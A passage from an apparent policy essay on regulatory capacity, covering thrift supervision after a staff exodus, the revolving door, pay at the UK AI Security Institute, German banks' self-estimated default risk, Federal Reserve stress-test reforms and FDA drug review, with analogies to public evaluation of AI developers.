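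The most persuasive test is a placebo, a comparison that should show no effect if the explanation is right. The researchers picked commercial banks in the same district that resembled the thrifts in size, capital and lending. These banks shared the local economy and could make the same kinds of loan, but they had different supervisors, who had not moved. The banks showed no extra risk-taking after the move, and the estimates were around a thousand times smaller than those for the thrifts.

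At the start of 1986, ten other districts promised 250 staff for six weeks of examinations in the Dallas district, where many thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose 76% above the previous year's level, and the additional risk-taking stopped, though Kandrac and Schlusche do not report that thrifts shed the risky investments they had already made. The halt is also weaker evidence than the original rise in risk-taking, because oil prices collapsed in early 1986, which would have discouraged property speculation in Texas whoever was examining the lenders.

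These results mostly show how lenders behaved with fewer supervisors, not whether the remaining supervisors reached accurate findings. The failures that followed are more direct evidence about accuracy. Failed thrifts in the Dallas district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed, so the authorities had either missed the problem or been unable to act on it. Each failure in the district also cost the government insurance fund at least 30 percentage points more, as a share of the thrift's assets. In the published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) attribute the higher costs to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts and to the fund taking on more bad assets.

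The kind of staff who left may have mattered as much as the number. The thrift system employed examiners, who checked the accounts for technical breaches of the rules, and supervisors, who visited thrifts and judged the quality of their loans and managers. Most of the supervisors left at once because of the move, but far fewer of the examiners, who worked for Washington, did. The bank's president had warned beforehand that supervisors' skills "are not routinely available in any job market". But examinations also fell, so the study cannot separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer examinations.

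No rival employer caused any of this. The bank's rather meagre relocation packages may have played a small part, but the thrifts had not outbid anybody. The case therefore supports the third premise but not the second. It is also extreme, because an agency that loses staff to better-paid jobs usually loses them one at a time and can replace some of them, although if Bond and Glode are right it loses the best ones first. A 10% loss concentrated among the ablest might do more harm than its size suggests, but the Little Rock figures can't be used to tell whether it does.

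Studies of less drastic changes have found similar effects. Kandrac and Schlusche cite Rezende and Wu, who found that banks examined more often had fewer loan losses. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who studied state banks that alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. The same banks corrected more problems when the stricter examiner took over, so the difference came from who was examining them.

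### The revolving door

Many of the people who leave a regulator go to work for the firms it oversees, or for the law firms that defend them. Movement between regulators and these firms, in either direction, is known as the revolving door. The usual worry is that officials will go easy on a firm that might hire them. Over time that could lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee.

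The opposite incentive is also plausible. A firm that wants help with an investigation will look for someone who has run one well, so an ambitious official may do best by being thorough. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues tested the two ideas on lawyers who had brought the SEC's civil cases over misleading accounts. As Bond and Glode summarise their findings, about a third of the lawyers left for the private sector, and those who left were the relatively tough ones. This suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job did not make the lawyers lenient while they were at the SEC, but also that the agency tended to lose its tougher lawyers.

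Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs in booms, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. The time they spent in regulation also shortened over the years, especially among the better educated. Moves into and out of regulation increased when enforcement was intense. If firms were rewarding officials for leniency, one would expect more exits when enforcement was slack. The researchers preferred the explanation that regulators acquire knowledge that becomes more valuable to banks when enforcement is intense.

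If that explanation is right, officials whose value depends on understanding complicated rules have a reason to keep the rules complicated. The study tracked flows of workers, so it could not observe whether a particular examiner had overlooked something at a particular bank. Enforcement could be tough overall even if examiners did banks a few damaging favours.

Barring the regulator's staff from moving to banks would also have a cost. In an extended version of Bond and Glode's model, young people accept lower pay at the regulator because they learn there, and those who become highly skilled move to a bank in mid-career. If the regulator forbade the move, the training would be worth less to recruits and the regulator would have to pay them more from the start. The regulator can also recruit from banks, since someone who has already made a fortune in banking may care less about salary and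 more about public service.

The balance may be different in AI than in finance. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer can build a reputation by breaking that developer's safeguards, because the result is easy to see and hard to dispute. The incentive is probably weaker in judgements that outsiders can't see, such as how strongly to word a private warning. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a tester who annoys one has put off a large share of potential employers, whereas a former SEC lawyer can choose among hundreds of firms.

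### Pay at the AI institutes

AISI's technical staff earn far more than most British civil servants. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards, which closed in September 2026, sets out five levels:

| Level | Salary |
|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 |

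Each salary is a normal civil service salary plus a technical allowance. At level 7, the top level, the allowance is £70,395 on a base of £74,605, which nearly doubles the pay. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that staff can spend the allowance like any other part of their salary. The employer's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base and adds about £21,600 at level 7. The bands leave little room to bargain. The institute's *Workstream Lead*, a job advertisement for research team leaders at £125,000 to £135,000, says that new entrants should expect to join at the minimum.

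The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the 2025 ceiling on the general U.S. federal pay scale as $195,200. Awards and bonuses could raise an employee's total to $250,600, and the personnel office could approve more for a few critical posts. The paper also cites median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry, using data from the pay-tracking website Levels.fyi. That figure is approximate because people report their own pay to the site. The institute is a think tank that campaigns for higher federal pay for AI experts. The figure also covers software engineers in general, while AISI and its American counterpart need people who can test frontier models, who may well be paid more.

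If those numbers are roughly right, an engineer at the American median who took a federal job at the general ceiling would give up about $305,000 a year. In Bond and Glode's terms, the intrinsic benefit of the federal job would have to be worth that much. Some people would accept the loss for a year or two, particularly if they had already made money or expected the experience to help them later, but far fewer would accept it for a whole career. At the very top, the America First Policy Institute relays a report that Meta offered some recruits packages worth up to $1.5 billion, and no public pay scale could compete with those.

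AISI's top research salary of £145,000 is about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, almost exactly the American general ceiling. But AISI has several times as many staff as its American counterpart, so the pay ceiling alone can't explain the gap in staffing. AISI has a larger budget, so it can hire more people at that salary. The salary is also more competitive than its dollar value suggests, because London salaries are generally lower than those in San Francisco. AISI's quick hiring probably helps too, since American federal hiring is slow.

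In the United States, experts who join the government from private firms also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, according to the America First Policy Institute. Someone with a large holding in a growing developer may lose more from the sale than from the lower salary. The rule sensibly prevents evaluators from owning part of what they evaluate, but it falls hardest on people whose earlier success would otherwise let them afford to take a public salary.

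Nationality and security rules can prevent a regulator from hiring a foreign specialist at any salary. The AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead*, an advertisement for a £125,000 post on chemical and biological risks, limits the job to British nationals who can obtain security clearance. The clearance normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and a higher level that the job may need requires around ten. The institute's technical jobs are mostly open to other nationalities, but this restriction applies in a field where few people can write the tests.

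### Who has moved

People have moved in both directions between developers and the institutes. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s advertisement for the red team lists former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its colleagues. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind as chief scientist. Jade Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

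AISI has lost senior researchers too. It now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. It does not give reasons, and Gal may simply have returned to university work. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) listed a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 in August 2025, and the institute's job board is still, or again, inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post. The top of its 2026 technical pay scale is also £145,000. Developers' pay probably rose over that year, and if so, the gap between their pay and AISI's widened most for the most senior staff.

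*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that Chris Fall left as director of the US agency CAISI in July 2026 after three months, with no reason given. He knew the salary when he accepted, so politics or the job itself is a more likely reason for leaving so soon.

A few prominent names are weak evidence either way. They over-represent senior people, who have the most offers and most visible careers, and leave out everyone who never applied. The SEC's yearly counts by profession were much more useful because they could show whether attorneys were leaving faster than accountants and whether a pay rise had slowed departures.

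AISI may also face a problem that the SEC did not. In Bond and Glode's model, only the regulator offers an intrinsic benefit, and few people join a bank to make banking safer. But AI developers employ safety researchers who believe in the work, and the America First Policy Institute observes that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission. If, in the earlier example, a job on a developer's safety team carries an intrinsic benefit of 10, against 12 at the public evaluator, the evaluator's advantage shrinks to 2. The worker who succeeds half the time, and who stayed when the alternative was a bank, now leaves because staying would mean giving up 10 in pay for that advantage of 2. To keep the 90% worker, the evaluator would have to pay about 98 when the developer pays 100.

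AISI therefore gains more from offering what developers can't than from appealing to a general sense of purpose. Its job advertisements promise early access to models from several competing companies, direct influence on government, and freedom from "product pressure". When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their new models for 17 days in autumn 2026, AISI temporarily lost one of its better arguments for taking a lower salary.

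## Banks that measure their own risk

A public evaluator that is short of experts can let the firm do the measuring and then check the result. German bank supervisors have done this since 2007, when they began letting large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. The German case is a good test of the fourth premise, that errors favour the firm, because borrowers eventually repay or default, and anyone with the records can compare the outcome with the bank's estimate.

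### Capital and the probability of default

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in, as opposed to the money it owes to depositors and other lenders. If a bank lends €100 and funds €8 of that with capital, it can lose €8 and still repay its depositors. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so owners don't bear the whole cost of a failure. Owners therefore tend to choose too little capital, so regulators require a minimum.

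The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on the first international rules for bank capital in 1988. Each asset had a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of its weighted assets. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so €100 of lending required €8 of capital whether the company was sound or struggling. Since struggling companies pay more interest, the rule encouraged banks to lend to them.

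Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks choose between two methods for setting a loan's weight. Under the standard approach, a loan to a company usually kept its weight of 100%. Under the alternative, the bank's internal models determined the weight. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its risk, which it uses with the supervisor's approval to calculate its required capital. Its main output is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its debts within the next year. The regulators' formula converts this probability into a weight. A borrower with a 0.38% chance of default gets a weight of about 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 requires €5.19 of capital.

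Supervisors left banks to estimate their own risk because the banks had records of past loans and people who could analyse them. Many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Their loan officers also knew things that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as how good its managers were. The banks had this information because they had made the loans, not because they had outbid anyone for it.

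Even approving the models strained supervisors. They required each bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. They generally examined models in the order banks applied, because they lacked the resources to examine them all at once.

### One borrower, two estimates

The queue for approval created an unusual experiment, which *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the Journal of Finance in 2022) studied. It used Germany's central register of large loans to compare banks' risk estimates with actual outcomes between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 had applied to use internal models, but they made about half of the loans.

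These banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. In the meantime they reported default probabilities for all their loans, but only those for approved portfolios affected required capital. A company might borrow from two banks, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year, but only the bank with the approved model could reduce its required capital by estimating a lower chance.

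| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets capital | Estimate does not yet set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate on the loan | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The risk estimates used to set banks' capital requirements were too low in all five years, during both recession and recovery. The banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

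These averages could mislead if the two columns contained different sorts of company or bank. The researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year and controlled for differences between banks. Reported default probabilities were 22 to 29% lower where they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For the median loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09, an increase of roughly 12.5 to 17.5%.

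Supervisors approved the better models first, which should have worked against this result. The approved models were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, but they underestimated the risk of nearly all borrowers.

The shortfall looks much bigger when actual default rates replace the reported probabilities. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would then have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About 70% of the increase came from the loans the banks had rated safest.

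| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting the loans by their reported probability probably exaggerates the top row. Honest estimates contain random errors, and the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose estimates were too low by chance. Random errors would also make the riskiest-looking loans turn out safer than reported, but those loans too defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. The comparison within companies avoids the sorting problem, so the 22 to 29% is a more reliable measure of the incentive's effect.

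The errors were largest where the banks had most to gain. Under the regulators' formula, required capital rises fastest with the probability of default when that probability is low, so understating a small probability saves more capital than understating a large one by the same amount. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same period. So did banks that relied more on lending for their income.

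Among banks that used internal models, however, larger ones understated default probabilities less than smaller ones. If superior resources caused the bias, we would expect larger banks to understate them more. The larger banks may have saved capital in other ways, since many used an advanced version of the rules that also let them estimate how much they would lose in a default. Still, a bank's need for capital predicts its errors better than its size does.

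### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew the true risk. A bank that thought a loan was safer would normally charge less for it. These banks charged more where they had reported less risk, even to the same company in the same period. Their final losses on those portfolios were also higher, by 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them by matching loan records with company accounts, which they could do for 11,759 of almost 300,000 yearly records.

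Higher interest income could in principle make up for thin capital if the banks kept it. During these years, the banks with internal models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders.

Behn and colleagues found that the bias was concentrated in new lending. When a bank moved an existing borrower to an approved model, the borrower's reported probability of default did not fall. Among loans under approved models, the estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for those made in the year before. There was no such difference among loans whose estimates didn't set capital requirements. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias may have arisen because loan officers stopped recording bad news that required judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers. If so, a supervisor could inspect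 the model for weeks without finding the fault, because it would lie in information the bank had left out.

The bias may also have more innocent causes. Suppose five banks honestly estimate the same company's default probability, and some guess too high and others too low. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the loan. Only its estimate enters the register, so the recorded estimates would be too low on average even if no bank deliberately understated the risk. Behn and colleagues accept that this winner's curse may explain part of the bias, but it does not explain why the winning banks charged more interest.

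Rigid rules might explain that, because supervisors expected banks to keep to their approved models and became suspicious if loan officers overrode them often, while banks could change their interest rates whenever they learned something new. If so, banks with more discretion should have produced better figures. But loans under the advanced rules, which left more to the bank, had lower risk weights and higher losses. This comparison is weak evidence, because most of the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the bank and the borrower.

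It is also unclear why the supervisors did not notice. They might have tolerated low estimates to encourage lending, although officials' later speeches suggest that the problem was unwelcome news to them. The data are also consistent with the banks having captured their supervisors. But supervisors acting in good faith could easily have missed the bias, because an estimated probability is hard to check.

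Re-running a test can show that its result was false, but a single default can't show that an estimated default rate of 1.8% was wrong. Suppose a supervisor examines a model that estimates a 1.8% annual default rate for 300 loans, when the true rate is 2.6%. About eight borrowers will default in a year, compared with the five the model implies. But even if the model were right, eight or more would default nearly one year in five, so the supervisor couldn't conclude that the model was wrong. Across 50,000 loans, the same error would mean about 1,300 defaults instead of 900, far too many to attribute to chance.

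The supervisors assessed models one at a time, whereas Behn and colleagues pooled them. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, already held the loan register and the company accounts from which the researchers inferred interest rates. It could have run much the same test without matching the banks' pay or computing power, but it would have had to wait several years for enough defaults.

### What internal models are good for

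A biased model can still be more useful than a fixed risk weight because it distinguishes sound companies from struggling ones. A bank then no longer needs the same capital for loans to both. After the reform, banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, with the largest increases going to companies with low default probabilities, as the regulators had intended.

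It is harder to say how much this improved lending. The companies that gained most were also the ones whose risk the banks understated most, so the banks' lending looked safer on paper than it was. Only large banks could afford to build the models, and they grew by taking business from smaller ones. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefit to borrowers against the danger of banks holding less capital.

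### Floors, reviews and penalties

Regulators kept internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on minimum values for the estimates, stricter instructions for producing them, and an output floor, which prevents a bank's total weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If a bank made only unsecured company loans and rated them all among the safest, it would need €1.90 of capital per €100 of loans under the models and €5.80 under the floor. Actual default rates implied €6.10, so the floor would have corrected most of the error without a supervisor having to find it.

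But a bank whose loans really are that safe also has to hold the €5.80. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, argues that such limits can backfire. In his theoretical model, a limit that ignores risk restricts lending by the safer banks, which pushes up interest rates. Higher rates make extra lending more profitable for the riskier banks, so they have more reason to choose an optimistic risk model.

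The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025, and Britain is due to start in January 2027. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, voted 6–1 to seek comment on new Basel III rules for the largest American banks. Its voting record shows no final version by the end of October (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Supervisors also re-examined models they had already approved. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which now supervises many of the German banks in the study, launched a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. AISI's whole technical staff is about that size, and the ECB's reviewers were examining a well-established type of model. The work is also ongoing, because banks have to keep revalidating and recalibrating their models.

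Colliard prefers penalties. If the regulator can punish a bank for losses that were very unlikely under the bank's own model, the bank has a reason to report honestly. Regulators have done this since the 1990s for trading risk. A bank estimates the daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, and must hold more capital if its losses exceed that estimate too often.

These penalties seem too weak. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. The extra capital they had to hold as a penalty was at most a third of the normal requirement, and banks that had understated their risk more often were less likely to switch to a stricter model. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to measure trading risk better, American banks understated it 50% more often. The latest Basel rules halve the extra capital.

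Hiding the risk of rare disasters is even harder to deter. Trading produces results every day, but a bank that hides the risk of a once-in-a-generation loss will look honest until the loss happens, and by then it may be bankrupt and impossible to punish. Colliard shows that a regulator could still encourage honesty by promising to rescue only banks that had reported high risk, but few governments could make that promise credibly.

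### Stress tests and the dispute over secret models

In the United States, the Federal Reserve does part of the measuring itself. Each year it uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, then uses the result to set part of that bank's required capital. The Federal Reserve announced that in the June 2026 test, the banks would lose more than $708 billion and their capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points but stay above the minimum.

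Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' models would solve the problem they found, because banks would adapt to those models too. Secrecy makes adapting harder, and for years the Federal Reserve did not publish its models in full. Hintze (2026) describes banks' complaint that the opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* records that several groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued in December 2024. Their objection was reasonable, because a mistake in a secret model can cost a bank billions and the people most likely to spot it aren't allowed to see the model.

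The Federal Reserve has since conceded most of what the banks wanted. In October 2025 it first voted to propose disclosing the models every year (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025). In February 2026 it froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test, so that it could first revise its models in response to comments. It made the final decision in September, again by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

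The public can now comment each year on the imagined recession and on any important change to the models. From 2028, capital requirements will depend on the average of two years' results. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

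Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) had predicted that banks would move into assets whose risk the published models understate, and buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a real crisis. He also expected comments to push requirements down, because banks would object when a model overstated their risk but not when it understated it.

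Some of the weakening came before any comments. Barr said that the proposed changes to three of the models would have made recent results about $115 billion more optimistic. The Federal Reserve expected a new revenue model to offset much of this, but that model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and costs. Barr warned that this would give banks a reason to make more optimistic estimates, a weakness that supervisor-run tests are supposed to avoid.

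He also doubted that the staff could publish the models, answer the comments and run the test every year with the resources they had. Long, expert comment letters take staff time to answer. By paying for such letters, the banks' larger budgets may now reduce the Federal Reserve's capacity to test the banks.

Barr proposed instead to stop deriving capital requirements directly from the test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then gain less from gaming it. They would probably also be less certain of their requirements, and uncertainty was already one of their complaints. It is too early to tell whether publication will do the damage he predicts.

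### Letting a firm score itself

The German banks had the skill and data to make useful risk estimates. They understated risk only where a low estimate saved them money. A regulator that bases a decision on a firm's own score should therefore expect the score to shift in the firm's favour, even if nobody lies.

An AI developer that tests its own model before release is in a similar position to a bank with an approved risk model, since a reassuring result lets the developer start selling sooner. The bias would be harder to detect than it was in Germany, because loan defaults have a common definition and happen thousands of times a year, whereas the AI failures that worry governments most are rare and may never have happened. A public evaluator could still use the German design by asking several developers to estimate the same risk in the same model, when only one of them would profit from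 a low estimate. It would have to allow for the chance that a competitor would profit from a high one.

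## Drug approval and the burden of proof

Banks' estimates of their own risk came out too low when supervisors used them to set capital. American drug companies also produce most of the evidence about their own products, and they spend far more on testing than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell a drug. Yet the FDA often turns down their applications. Preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* show that, among applications filed in fiscal 2024, 68% of standard ones were approved at the first attempt, as were 76% of priority ones, which are for drugs that might greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

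The FDA sometimes refuses applications for reasons other than doubts about the drug. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the agency rejects too many applications it could eventually approve, often because of problems at a factory. (The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, or PDUFA, lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing drugs.) Still, an agency that can refuse so many applications from much richer companies is a serious counter-example to the fifth premise, that nothing else a public body has makes up for a lack of resources.

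### From first trial to decision

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Researchers first run small trials to find a safe dose and look for signs of benefit. Pivotal trials, which decide the application, usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, so any difference in the groups' results should come from the treatment or chance.

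The company designs, pays for and runs these trials, but it normally meets FDA reviewers before the pivotal ones begin. The reviewers comment on the number of patients, the comparison treatment and the primary outcome, which is the measure that will determine whether the trial succeeded, such as deaths within a year. The company commits to that outcome and a method of analysis before anyone knows the results.

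Fixing the outcome in advance limits what a company can gain by measuring more things. Suppose a drug is useless and the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each of which has a 5% chance of seeming to show a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If the company has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance stays at 5%. If the FDA also wants a second successful trial, it falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The company can't keep running trials until two succeed, because it also has to tell the agency about the failures. The FDA has traditionally wanted two trials but often accepts one with supporting evidence. Marty Makary, its commissioner until May 2026, wanted to reduce the number further. *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026) lists that plan among those whose future became uncertain when he resigned.

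When the trials end, the company submits data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians repeat the company's analysis and try others, such as counting everyone who dropped out as a treatment failure. Doctors at the agency read the records of patients who died or had serious side effects. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the original medical records with the submitted data, and may inspect the factory too. The agency then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining what is wrong with the application. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

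### Who loses when evidence is missing

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing. Drug companies in the United States used to face a lighter burden for new drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She was still holding up the application in November 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had only noticed that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, which took far less work than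 discovering the birth defects herself.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval. An overworked reviewer who did nothing would now delay a drug instead of letting it through. This shifted much of the burden of an understaffed FDA onto the companies and onto patients waiting for useful drugs.

Under this rule, the company has to look for evidence of benefit and harm at its own expense, because it can't sell the drug otherwise. The agency does much less searching itself and mostly checks whether the evidence supports the company's claims. A richer company can run larger trials, but the agency doesn't need more hospitals of its own to check them.

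Rare side effects still have to be searched for. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives 3,000 people the drug has only a 26% chance of producing at least one case, and a single case would probably look like a coincidence. Doctors usually learn of such effects after approval, when many more people take the drug.

After approval, the burden of proof largely reverses, because the drug stays on sale unless the FDA acts. The agency can require further studies as a condition of approval, but Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of them are behind schedule. The same companies complete the trials they need for approval. The comparison is imperfect, since patients have less reason to join a trial of a drug their doctor can already prescribe, but the delays are what one would expect when a company loses little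 by not producing the evidence.

### A re-analysis that changed the outcome

In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy wanted to sell its gout drug Anturane (sulfinpyrazone) to heart attack survivors. It had paid for a large randomised trial, whose organisers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the drug cut sudden deaths by about three-quarters in the first six months or so of treatment. Anturane was already on sale for gout, so the company needed the FDA to approve only the new use.

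The agency refused, and two of its officials explained why in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (Temple and Pledger, 1980). FDA reviewers had gone back to the records of the patients who died and found the trial's classification of the deaths unreliable. The striking effect on "sudden" deaths depended heavily on that classification and on which deaths the organisers had left out.

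Deaths from any cause are harder to misclassify than deaths from a specific cause. The trial's organisers dropped 71 patients from the main analysis after deciding that these patients should never have been enrolled. The textbook *Fundamentals of Clinical Trials*, by Friedman, Furberg and DeMets, uses the resulting figures to show why such exclusions are dangerous.

| Patients | Deaths on sulfinpyrazone | Deaths on placebo |
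|---|---|---|
| Kept in the main analysis | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |
| Dropped as ineligible | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |
| Everyone | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |

Among the patients who stayed in the analysis, a difference as large as the one between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the drug did nothing. With everyone included, the figure was about 20%. Leaving out a few dozen people made weak evidence look fairly strong. The organisers may not have intended this, but anyone who chooses whom to exclude after patients have begun to die may be influenced by knowing who died.

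A few reviewers with access to the records had overturned the main finding of a trial published in a leading medical journal. They did not need to repeat the trial, which they could not have afforded. They only had to show that the company had failed to prove the drug worked. They did not have to prove that it was useless, and it may have worked a little.

### What the trials and the reviews cost

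Moore, Heyward and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in the Estimated Costs of Pivotal Clinical Benefit Trials*, estimated the cost of the pivotal trials for 101 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2017. The median cost per drug was $48 million, and costs for the middle half of the drugs ranged from $20 million to $102 million.

The FDA spent about $1.76 billion on reviewing drugs in fiscal 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. This paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Running the pivotal trials itself for 56 new drugs, about a year's worth of approvals, would have cost the agency about $2.7 billion at the median price, more than its whole review budget. The actual cost would be much higher, because a few trials are extremely expensive and many drugs fail after going through trials. The review budget also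 covers changes to existing drugs, early trial plans and safety monitoring.

The gap is wider still when all of the industry's research is included. The Congressional Budget Office put drug companies' research and development spending at $83 billion in 2019, nearly 50 times what the FDA now spends on drug review. The ratio of OpenAI's computing bill to AISI's budget is similar. Being outspent fifty to one therefore doesn't by itself prevent a regulator from reaching sound findings.

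### User fees

The FDA could not always keep up with drug applications. The Chamber of Commerce says that reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, the year Congress passed the user fee law, and that the median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. An average and a median are not quite comparable, and the Chamber, whose members benefit from quick reviews, gives the law all the credit. But companies had good reason to pay for more reviewers, since they lost sales with every month of delay.

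Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the industry's fees, including how quickly it will decide on applications. Congress then has to renew the fee law. A formula in the law sets each year's revenue target by adding amounts for inflation, workload and new posts to the previous year's fee revenue. In fiscal 2025 the target was $1.479 billion. The FDA aims to raise 20% of the target from fees on new applications and 80% from annual fees on approved drugs. The fee for a full application was $4.3 million that year, about a tenth of the cost of the median drug's pivotal trials. The agency pools the fees, and a company isn't entitled to a refund if its application is refused.

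Fees paid for $1.360 billion, or about 77%, of the FDA's drug-review spending in fiscal 2025, and Congress provided the other $399 million. To stop the fees from replacing public money, the law requires the agency to spend at least as much of its own appropriation on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was only $288 million. In a wider programme that includes generic drugs, fees rose from $1.31 billion to $1.81 billion between fiscal 2021 and 2026, while public money stayed at about $690 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

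The current law expires in September 2027, and Congress has not yet renewed it. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises drug companies, describes the proposed agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA published the proposal on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. In November, RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* (2026) reported that a senior official thought the midterm elections were unlikely to hinder renewal.

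The renewals give the industry some influence over the FDA, because the agency can't easily walk away from the talks. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade body, recalls that the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as earlier laws neared expiry. In the latest round, the government wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the industry appears to have replaced it with a $2 million fee cut for companies that ran them in the United States. That concession concerned where trials take place, not how strictly the FDA judges them, but the same negotiations also set deadlines for the FDA's decisions, and those deadlines could affect safety.

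### Whether the deadlines harmed safety

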